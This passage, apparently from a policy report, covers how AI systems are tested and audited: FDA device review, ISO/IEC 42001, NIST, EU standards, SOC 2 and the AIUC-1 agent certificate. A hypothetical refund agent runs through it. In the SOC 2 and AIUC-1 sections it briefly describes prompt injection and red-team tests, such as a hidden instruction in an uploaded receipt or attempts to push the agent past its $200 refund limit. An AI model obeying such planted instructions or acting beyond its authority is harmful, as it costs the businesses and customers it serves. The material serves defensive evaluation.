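Medical device law focuses instead on whether the product works well enough on patients. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 as the first device of its kind.

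The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The developer sponsored the trial, but an independent centre graded the patients' images to establish who had the disease. The software correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild damage, so it missed about one in eight of those who should have seen a specialist. It also correctly identified 89.5% of the patients who did not have more than mild damage.

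FDA reviewers judge whether the trial supports the claims a company wants to make. They can demand more data, and inspectors can visit trial sites, but they don't normally repeat the trial. This is closer to step 3, outside review, than to step 4. The review is still demanding, because the developer needs results from real patients, and outsiders supplied the answers used to score its software. In Illinois, the best evidence available to an auditor may be tests that a developer designed, ran and scored alone.

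The software also has to pass a review in the EU, where a notified body generally has to assess diagnostic software of this kind. The same procedure will later cover obligations under the AI Act. The two systems divide the work as follows.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the performance data | The manufacturer, usually through studies it pays for | The manufacturer, usually through studies it pays for |
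| Who checks the data | FDA, a public regulator | A notified body that the manufacturer chooses and pays |
| Does the checker test the device? | Not normally | It must test where appropriate, or ask the manufacturer to |
| What the public can read | A summary of the evidence behind the decision | Much less for most diagnostic software |

Manufacturers also pay fees to the FDA, but a manufacturer that dislikes the FDA's questions can't take its application to another reviewer, as it could in Europe by choosing a different notified body. The American system therefore looks more independent, although neither the FDA nor a notified body usually runs the software.

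The 2018 trial was unusually thorough. Most AI devices reach the American market by a shorter route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial in patients. The FDA may also approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that the manufacturer can make and test software updates within the plan itself, without a new application.

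In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues independently tested seven eye-screening algorithms from five companies, one of them already authorised by the FDA, on about 312,000 images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Depending on the algorithm, the software caught 51% to 86% of patients who needed referral, and most of the algorithms did no better than the human graders. The test was harsh in that it included poor-quality images, which a clinic might have retaken. But clinics do produce poor images, and a hospital choosing between the seven products could not have used each company's own trial to learn how much they differed. No regulator had required the comparison, and the companies took part voluntarily.

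## What do voluntary standards ask for, and how do they become legal requirements?

A company can choose to follow a published standard even where no regulator requires an outside test. None of the main AI standards requires an outsider to run the system. Governments give such standards legal force in several ways. The first standard to gain it under the EU's AI Act, in October 2026, covers how a company manages itself.

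| Standard | What it asks for on testing | Step |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented plans and criteria for testing | 1, or 3 with a certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Measured performance, with assessors who did not build the system | 2 |
| AI Controls Matrix | Red-teaming by the company and a yearly independent assessment | 2, or 3 if the assessor is an outsider |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | Methods for people who have already decided to test | None |

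### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to handle its AI. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces its text without changes. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for these certifiers.

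The main clauses require risk assessments, a plan for treating the risks, internal audits and reviews by senior management. An annex then lists 38 controls. The testing control requires the organisation to "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system" and to specify criteria for using them, but an organisation may leave out any of the 38 controls if it justifies the omission in writing. Guidance in a second annex says the organisation should evaluate the system against its documented criteria. The word "should" makes this advice, so an organisation can ignore it without explaining why.

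Two of the main clauses are firmer. They require the organisation to monitor whether its controls are effective and to verify that its plan for treating risks works. Neither clause mentions tests, so a review of logs and incident reports might satisfy both.

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent applies for a certificate. The auditor reads the refund policy, risk assessment and test plan, interviews the supervisor, and checks that staff ran the planned tests. If the plan was to try 50 ordinary refund requests, and the records show that the agent handled them correctly, the auditor has evidence that the retailer did what the standard requires. The auditor may ask for a demonstration, but nobody has to test whether the agent would grant a $900 refund. The retailer also sets the scope of the management system. It could include warehouse stock forecasting and leave out customer service,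 so a buyer needs to read the scope as well as the certificate.

A standard that covers hospitals, retailers and chip designers can hardly prescribe a test for each. Its definition of a control does include a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, comes closer to testing, although it offers no certificate. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes the outcomes a well-run organisation would achieve in each. Under "measure", the organisation demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to those of its intended use. It also evaluates safety, security and bias, and checks whether its metrics and tests are effective. For the refund agent, this would mean testing with realistic simulated customers, then checking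 whether they were too polite to expose the agent's faults.

The framework also calls for regular assessments that involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. A company can therefore use an expert from another department, much as a bank could use its own validators under SR 11-7.

NIST has published a table that matches the outcomes in its AI framework to parts of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs an inventory of AI systems, for example, with the ISO guidance on documenting data, tools, computing resources and staff. Such tables save work for a company whose customers ask for different frameworks. They can also mislead, because matched clauses may require different amounts of work. For example, NIST's framework describes measured performance, while the ISO control on testing asks for documented measures and criteria.

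### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a more detailed list of safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix. The list includes a safeguard on audits: "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually."

The auditor's task is more modest. For a company that develops models, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) direct the auditor to obtain existing reports, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 report, and check their scope, their frequency and whether the company fixed earlier problems. A management system certificate can therefore serve as evidence of the yearly assessment, and a customer who receives both documents may be getting the same evidence twice.

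The guidelines are stricter about filters. The auditor must make sure that the developer regularly red-teams its input controls, including with attacks hidden in images or written in other languages, and uses the findings to improve them. This requires the developer to test and the auditor to read the results. The guidelines also tell the auditor to evaluate the model's built-in guardrails. A thorough auditor might do this by testing them, but the guidelines don't require it.

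The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is a separate set of guidelines for companies that buy AI, like the retailer. The auditor confirms that the customer doesn't rely solely on its supplier's audits and that it red-teams its own input and output controls with attacks that suit its business. This is probably the most useful demand in any of the four standards, because the supplier of the refund agent may have tested its model against thousands of attacks without knowing that this retailer has a $200 limit. The customer may "conduct or commission" the yearly assessment, as long as the people who manage the AI don't control the assessment, so an independent team on the retailer's payroll might be enough.

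### Standards for the tests themselves

ISO and IEC are also writing a series on how to test AI, numbered 42119. ISO (2026) lists Part 3, which covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, as a final draft. ISO released an earlier draft in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). Formal methods use mathematical proofs to establish how software behaves. They could prove that the retailer's payment software never pays out more than $200, but proving anything about what a language model will promise a customer is much harder.

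These documents give guidance on how to test, but they don't specify who must test or what result counts as a pass, so they matter mainly if a law, a contract or another standard refers to them.

### How a European standard gains legal force

The EU has the most formal process for giving voluntary standards legal effect. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write a standard for part of a law. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares a draft, and national standards bodies comment on it in a stage called the enquiry and normally vote on the final version. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity.

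A provider can show compliance without following the standard, but it then has to make the whole case itself. If it follows the standard, a regulator who doubts its compliance has to find something wrong. Few companies will give up that advantage, so a voluntary standard tends to become the normal way of obeying the law.

The first example under the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. National bodies could comment on the draft between 30 October 2025 and 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and that it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published its decision.

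EN 18286 helps the recruitment firm from the earlier example meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. Smith explains that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole Act, and Article 17 requires the firm to have procedures for testing its product. But having those procedures doesn't show how the product performs in tests, so EN 18286 gives the firm no presumption that its rankings are accurate or that they treat people who took parental leave fairly.

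The Commission had already considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and found it unsuitable, partly because the standard and the AI Act define risk differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. An organisation judges it largely against its own objectives, although it must also consider consequences for individuals and society. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. For example, a delayed product launch is a risk under ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the Act covers harm to people, such as a rejected applicant. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

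Standards that cover the product in more detail are further from completion. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for enquiry in May. A catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, lists 7 May 2026 as the start of its enquiry and January 2027 as its forecast publication date. The cybersecurity draft comes closest to covering the testing of controls, because it aims to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a given security goal.

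The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards is some reason for optimism, because it requires tests in a harmonised standard to be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance objectively. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems.

Faster publication may let weak tests into AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the two bodies would skip the final vote on AI standards if the enquiry went well, and deal with comments in the next version. It called the measure exceptional and temporary. While it applies, CEN and CENELEC could publish a test even if a national body had said during the enquiry that it was too easy.

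### Illinois and a standard that doesn't exist yet

A statute can also refer to a standard that somebody else maintains. The Illinois law on frontier developers requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". In American accounting, that phrase means the profession's own rules for auditing financial statements. No comparable rules exist for auditing a developer's plan to prevent catastrophes. Whoever writes the first widely accepted set may in effect decide whether an Illinois auditor has to run an AI model.

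A rule can require auditors to follow standards that have not yet been written down. In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began requiring auditors to state that they had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The accountants' professional institute didn't approve a written set until 1948. Financial auditors could work in the meantime because they had decades of common practice to draw on, but auditors of frontier AI have very little.

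California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to establish standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the measure. California will thus begin writing audit standards before it requires any developer to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois has set a date for the audits and left the standards to others.

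### Defences for companies that follow a framework

Texas rewards companies for following a framework but doesn't require them to. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a company can escape liability for a violation if it discovers the violation itself through certain methods. These include testing, such as red-teaming, and internal review. Internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to NIST's framework, or with another recognised framework.

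So a company can qualify for this defence without outside help, either by red-teaming its own system or by keeping good internal processes. The defence may not matter much in practice, because most of the Texas prohibitions that apply to private companies require intent, such as an intent to discriminate unlawfully, and red-teaming seldom shows what a company intended.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given a legal defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework, but it never took effect. The Act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026 passed a narrower replacement, due to start in January 2027, without the risk-management duties that had made those frameworks relevant. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly for the Colorado defence would have spent money without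 getting that defence.

### Laws that copy the laboratories

Legislators sometimes turn companies' voluntary practices into law without going through a standards body. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous AI abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish them.

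The legislature copied the requirements for documents more closely than those for outside testing, which developers only have to describe. Later standards could still affect what developers publish, because a developer must explain how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If red-teaming by outsiders became part of an accepted international standard, a developer that avoided it would have to publish a framework that obviously lacked it.

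### Do standards anticipate law?

A common argument for adopting a voluntary standard early is that the law will eventually follow it, but the evidence is mixed. In the United States, NIST's framework came out before both the Colorado and the Texas laws, and the Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers are using it as a baseline. But Colorado dropped its version of the defence within two years, and ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared a few months before the EU adopted the AI Act, failed the Commission's review.

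In Europe, the law came before the standards. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and CEN and CENELEC set up their committee that June. The Commission formally requested standards in 2023, before the Act was final. The committee had five years' notice, but its first standard gained legal effect more than two years after the Act was published. Late standards were one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations.

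An industry may also write a standard while a regulator is threatening to write one. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented roughly $20 million of stock and customer debts. Its auditors had examined the paperwork without visiting the warehouses, because accepted practice didn't require a visit. In 1939, while the SEC was still investigating, the accountants' institute told its members to observe stock being counted and to ask customers to confirm their debts. The SEC then decided to leave detailed procedures to the profession, but the accountants had to accept a real test to keep that control. An industry that wrote a standard for AI audits requiring only documents would concede much less than the accountants did.

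The lack of a standard can delay regulation too. In comments quoted in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a human-resources trade group opposed compulsory audits of hiring software, arguing that there were not yet mature, accepted standards for measuring bias. TechNet, a technology industry group, also called compulsory audits premature. NTIA acknowledged the shortage of standards but thought that requiring evaluations where warranted would encourage better ones.

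These cases show that a voluntary standard is a poor guide to what the law will require. Adopting one early may help a company build good habits, and a customer may insist on it, but legislators decide whether it brings any legal benefit, and they can reverse that decision.

### Who writes the standards?

When a standard can be used to determine compliance, the companies it covers have a strong incentive to help write it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the standards committee to publish its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name the clients they represent.

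The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure is weak evidence because the Commission holds no official statistics on the subject, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, which was one of the campaigners' complaints.

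Other interests do have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. But the EU gives the confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields, including AI, which is less than a large technology company could spend on a handful of engineers.

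The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 supports the conclusion about review, since an industry that controlled the process would presumably have got its existing certificates accepted. The European Parliament and member states can also formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

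Engineers' expertise is a good reason to let them decide how to measure something, but not how much harm is acceptable. They can specify how to count the supporters whom the stadium's face-recognition software wrongly matches to the banned list. Whether to tolerate one wrong match in 1,000 or one in 100,000 is a political decision. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, asked in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) for laws with enough substance to leave standards bodies little discretion, and for safeguards against delegating lawmaking to them.

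Industry can also benefit from a standard that sets no numerical limit. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own "acceptable error rates". If a harmonised standard did the same, a provider could choose its own pass mark, run the test and then be presumed to have complied with the law. Legislators could prevent this by setting the limits for the most serious errors themselves and letting the committee decide how to measure them.

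## What evidence do customers and insurers ask AI suppliers for?

Business customers can ask AI suppliers for completed questionnaires, policies and auditors' reports on information security, but these documents rarely show how a model behaves. AIUC-1, a new certificate for AI agents, adds technical tests at least every three months, which is more than European or American law requires for ordinary business AI. But only a few companies have announced that they hold the certificate, and the company that wrote the standard also runs the tests and arranges insurance.

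### What a buyer can ask for

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example is choosing a supplier for its refund agent. The table lists the evidence it could ask for and places each item on the four-step scale.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Step | What the retailer still might not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The supplier | 1 | Whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | 3 | What the agent says and pays |
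| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | 3 | Whether the supplier's tests were any good |
| Red-team report | The supplier or a firm it hires | 2, or 4 if the tester is independent | Whether attacks aimed at this retailer would work |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC and an outside auditor | 3 and 4 | Whether the retailer's own settings are safe |

A questionnaire is inexpensive and covers many topics. It might ask whether the supplier tests its agent against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. A supplier could truthfully answer yes even if one engineer had spent only an afternoon on that testing. The answers are stronger evidence if the contract makes the supplier liable for false ones.

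A red-team report is more useful if it shows exactly what the testers attacked. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind AIUC-1, told the Financial Stability Board in its *Response to Consultation* that such evidence should include the versions of the model and its components, the agent's tools and permissions, the test methods and their limitations, and the results of any retest after fixes. If a report omits the agent's tools, a customer or insurer can't tell whether the tested system was able to make payments, for example.

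### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the controls a service company uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. Licensed independent accountants assess these controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security. The supplier can add other subjects, including privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation).

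A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date and includes the auditor's opinion on whether they are suitably designed. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and also includes an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively. For a Type 2 report on the refund agent's supplier, the auditor might pick 25 software changes made between January and June and check that a second engineer approved each one. This is good evidence of how the supplier changes its software, but it doesn't show what the agent does when a customer demands $900.

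Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. In practice, the supplier partly decides what the audit covers. If it adds processing integrity and lists the refund cap as one of its controls, a Type 2 auditor has to test the cap, but the supplier can leave the cap out. The report may also exclude the company that provides the underlying model and assume that the retailer sets the refund limit itself. A buyer who reads only the auditor's opinion could miss both points.

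The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A separate proposal, covered in November, would change how a SOC 2 report describes the company's system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Criteria that mention AI could still leave a model's behaviour untested if they require only good governance.

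### The right to audit

A contract can give a customer the right to inspect its supplier. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to confirm that a customer's purchasing policies and contracts state its audit requirements for vendors. Sometimes the law requires the contract to include audit rights. Under EU data protection law, a company that handles personal data for another must agree by contract to allow audits and inspections. The Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires European banks to secure rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support critical or important functions.

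A small retailer may find such a right hard to obtain or use. A supplier with thousands of customers would rather send each one a SOC 2 report than let each one inspect it. A right to inspect records also doesn't clearly include a right to attack the agent, and the supplier's terms may forbid hostile testing without its consent. The retailer would do better with a clause that lets it, or a tester it appoints, attack a copy of the agent configured with the retailer's settings, and that requires the supplier to give notice whenever it changes the model.

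### Government buyers and private ones

Some governments require tests of the AI they use. *Statement 28* of an Australian government standard requires agencies to test a system's safety measures by giving it incorrect or harmful inputs and deliberately causing faults. Agencies must also test its reliability over an extended period and under extreme conditions. Red-teaming is recommended (agencies "should" do it) but not required.

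The White House budget office told US federal agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before using it. An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model can query the service and study the answers. The EU's voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI provide for audits of the supplier. Both measures improve on leaving testing to the supplier by giving the buyer more control, but neither requires an independent outsider to run the system.

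Private buyers' demands are harder to establish, because most of the firms that describe strong demand sell something that would meet it. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies against AIUC-1, quotes one of its own partners as saying that enterprises ask AI vendors questions "that policies alone cannot settle". Mindgard, which sells automated red-teaming, tells readers in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that boards and customers will expect them to know about AIUC-1. Zeltser is more cautious, and writes that the clearest reason for a vendor to get the certificate "would be buyers asking for it", then discusses what the vendor might gain if they don't.

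### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC launched its standard in 2025 and revises it every quarter. The 15 July 2026 version has 51 requirements in force across six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Most call for a policy, a record or a safeguard, and six call for third-party testing at least every three months.

| Subject of the test | What a tester might do to the refund agent |
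|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Hide an instruction in an uploaded receipt |
| Harmful output | Provoke it into insulting a customer |
| Output outside its purpose | Ask it for medical advice |
| Other risks named in the supplier's own list | Try to learn which customers carry a fraud flag |
| Invented facts | Ask about a returns policy that doesn't exist |
| Use of tools | Try to obtain a $900 refund |

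Under five of these requirements, the supplier must appoint expert third parties. The requirement on attacks has "third-party testing" in its title, but its text requires only a testing programme. AIUC lists it among the external evaluations, so the mismatch is probably loose drafting.

AIUC's submission includes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence starts with the agent's tool-access settings, transaction limits and tool-call records. An independent tester then tries to make the agent act outside its authority. This evidence is much closer to what the retailer needs than anything in SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. However, human approval of sensitive payments is optional, so a refund agent could be certified without it.

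Other parts of the standard rely more on documents. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model. That is sensible for a small supplier, which could hardly run such tests, but it means the certificate relies mainly on the developer's own findings on this point. The July text also sets no maximum failure rate for any of the six tests. A buyer therefore needs to see the results as well as the certificate.

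The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. Mindgard says the test library has more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variations on the same kinds of attack. KPMG (2026) announced that its certified system, aIQ Capture, underwent more than 900 technical tests. If most of those tests were irrelevant to the system's tools and permissions, a hundred well-chosen attacks would have been more informative.

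### Who tests and who audits

AIUC runs the technical tests. An outside firm that AIUC has accredited, meaning formally recognised as competent, audits the supplier's operational controls once a year. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. AIUC and Schellman, the first accredited auditor, both say that AIUC does the testing, and the British certifier BSI offers only the audit of operational controls on its page about the scheme, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Mindgard, however, writes that the accredited auditor performs the testing.

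That audit can still cover much more than policies. According to Sensiba, the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, which would reveal a refund ceiling left at $2,000 after a trial. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other auditors in the scheme. Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation on 4 November.

The supplier chooses its auditor, and Zeltser warns that auditors competing for repeat business may not look very hard. SOC 2 has suffered from firms that promise a "fast and easy" report. AIUC also has some reason to want a supplier's safeguards to pass its tests because, according to Schellman, it first works with the supplier to fix gaps in its policies and technical safeguards.

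### After a failed test

The standard requires the supplier to record test results and track repairs. For attacks, the supplier should also assign each weakness an owner and a deadline based on severity. A supplier that fails before certification can presumably fix the weakness and try again.

It is less clear what happens when a supplier fails a test after certification. The certificate lasts 12 months, and Mindgard writes that a supplier must pass quarterly tests to keep it, but that AIUC had published no procedure or grace period for a supplier that fails one. AIUC's July submission cites an AIUC page on re-certification, so this may have changed. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the retailer signs a contract in November relying on a January certificate, it would need to ask for the October test results.

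A buyer also needs to check which agent AIUC tested. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which to submit. AIUC proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, so it could presumably adopt one for its own standard.

Even a well-defined certificate may not cover the retailer's version, because the supplier's test agent may have had a $50 limit and no voucher tool. AIUC acknowledges, against its commercial interest, that a supplier's certificate can't by itself show that a particular use of the system "is appropriately configured and controlled" on the customer's premises.

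### How many companies hold it

The number of certified companies is unclear. Mindgard names ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, as the first. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May, KPMG followed in August, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported another in November. Fieldguide, KPMG and BlackLine each described themselves as the first in their category, which suggests the market is still small. Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase contributed to the standard, but contributing doesn't certify a company's products.

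Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies in its STAR registry, a public list of cloud and AI providers' security controls, can add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries. The listing helps buyers find certified suppliers but adds no further test. The Alliance is a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its endorsement isn't entirely independent.

In October, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because each covers much of what the other misses. It may also increase demand for AIUC-1 testing more than AIUC could alone, since many buyers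 already ask for SOC 2 and accountants can now offer them the AIUC-1 tests at the same time.

### Can an insurer be an honest tester?

AIUC's founders argue that selling insurance gives the company a reason to certify honestly, because its insurance business suffers if it certifies a dangerous agent that then causes losses. In *AIUC $40m*, a commentary on the company's fundraising, Neely (2026) expects insurance to discipline companies faster than government frameworks do, because an underwriter puts a price on failures and writes down what it won't cover. For example, a supplier has an immediate reason to cap refunds if its premium will double unless it does.

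There are precedents for insurers inspecting what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. For the same reason, it had nothing to gain from a lenient inspection.

AIUC has less money at stake than an insurer that pays claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the cover, while a licensed partner issues the policy and pays the claims. Beazley, a British insurer, is one named partner. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how the policies perform. If a certified agent caused a $5 million loss, the partner would pay the claim. AIUC might lose some commission, and the partner might leave after several years of heavy losses.

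Companies can also buy the certificate without the insurance. If an uninsured agent fails, AIUC keeps its fee and pays no claim, so it risks only its reputation. The founders' argument therefore applies fully only to agents that AIUC both certifies and insures, and a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether AIUC also insures the agent.

An insurer also cares about safety only as far as it affects the losses it covers. A mistaken $900 payment is a clear loss, but if the agent wrongly refuses a customer a $40 refund, the customer will probably give up and the mistake may never appear in a claim. An insurer could reasonably ignore that mistake, even though the agent might make it thousands of times.

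The strongest criticism, which Zeltser makes, is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser's closest precedent is the credit rating agencies, which gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis while the companies they rated were paying them. The security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's investors also expect growth, and it will grow faster if it certifies more companies.

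None of this shows that AIUC's tests are lenient. The scheme is too new for anyone to compare the failures of certified and uncertified agents. AIUC discloses its commercial interest, and it warns that relying on a few assurance providers could give many institutions the same false confidence. The more successful AIUC becomes, the more that warning will apply to it. AIUC could answer some of the doubts by publishing how often agents fail its tests, since outsiders could then see whether it passes every agent.

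### What other insurers do

Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability that covers any actual or alleged use of AI. These exclusions don't require testing, but they may lead companies to specialist insurers that test AI.

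The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018. It examines how well an AI product performs, then insures the supplier's promise that the product will keep performing that well. Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced similar cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 and also assesses the model first. These assessments resemble Hartford's boiler inspections more closely than AIUC-1 does, because insurers use them mainly to decide whether to insure the product and at what price. But outsiders learn less from them, since an insurer has little reason to publish its assessment.

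### Do buyers ask for more than the law does?

The most demanding buyers of ordinary business AI can require independent testing. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American frontier laws require anyone outside the supplier to test the retailer's refund agent, and even the recruitment firm is allowed to assess its own high-risk software. If the retailer insists on AIUC-1, it gets outside testing every quarter (step 4).

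Most buyers probably still settle for a questionnaire and a SOC 2 report. A retailer that lacks the expertise to read a red-team report and is too small to negotiate will accept whatever the supplier offers everyone else.

Buyers also ask mainly about harm to themselves. An employer that buys the recruitment tool wants to know whether it leaks data or ranks candidates badly, and perhaps whether it could lead to a lawsuit. An applicant whom the tool marks down for taking parental leave isn't a party to the contract, so they can't ask the supplier for anything.

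## How does an outside tester test a control?

An outside tester turns the written control into a claim that a test could disprove, then tries to disprove it. The tester has to specify which version of the system to test, decide what sort of attacker to imitate, prepare ordinary and hostile cases, run them and grade the results. After any repair, the tester has to repeat much of this work. Recent studies show that using different attacks or a different grader can change a result fourfold or more, even when the system stays the same.

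Published guidance covers only part of this work. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. It excludes red-teaming and leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. A tester of the retailer's refund agent would have to do red-teaming and handle those problems too.

### From a policy to a claim

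The retailer's policy forbids the agent to refund more than $200 without a supervisor's approval. That rule is too vague to test, because the limit could apply to each payment, order or customer, and store vouchers might or might not count. The tester should settle these points with the retailer in writing before seeing any results, because a retailer that has just seen the agent issue a $900 voucher has a reason to decide that vouchers don't count.

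A testable version might be: "A customer who can only send messages and upload files cannot get more than $200 in money or vouchers on one order without a supervisor's approval." The tester also has to check for wrongful refusals, as in China's chatbot tests, using a claim such as "the agent pays at least 98% of valid claims under $200".

Researchers often skip this step. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the grading software.

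### Fixing the version

The result applies only to the system tested, so the tester records the model version, the company that hosts it, the agent's instructions, tools and limits, and the settings that control how much its answers vary. NAAIMES also recommends keeping full logs of every run. The same model can behave differently on another company's servers, or after the host changes a setting without telling anyone. The tester should therefore compare some early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap.

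Nobody will have published scores for this retailer's agent, but the tester can rerun some of the supplier's tests. If the supplier reported 2% failures and the tester gets 12%, they may have tested different systems, or the supplier may have left out bad runs. A matching figure shows that the supplier reported its tests accurately, but the tests could still be too easy.

Hostile tests normally run on a copy of the agent with dummy money, and the copy may differ from the live system. For example, the retailer may have cleaned up the copy's settings for the test. The tester should compare the two configurations before and after testing.

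### Choosing an attacker

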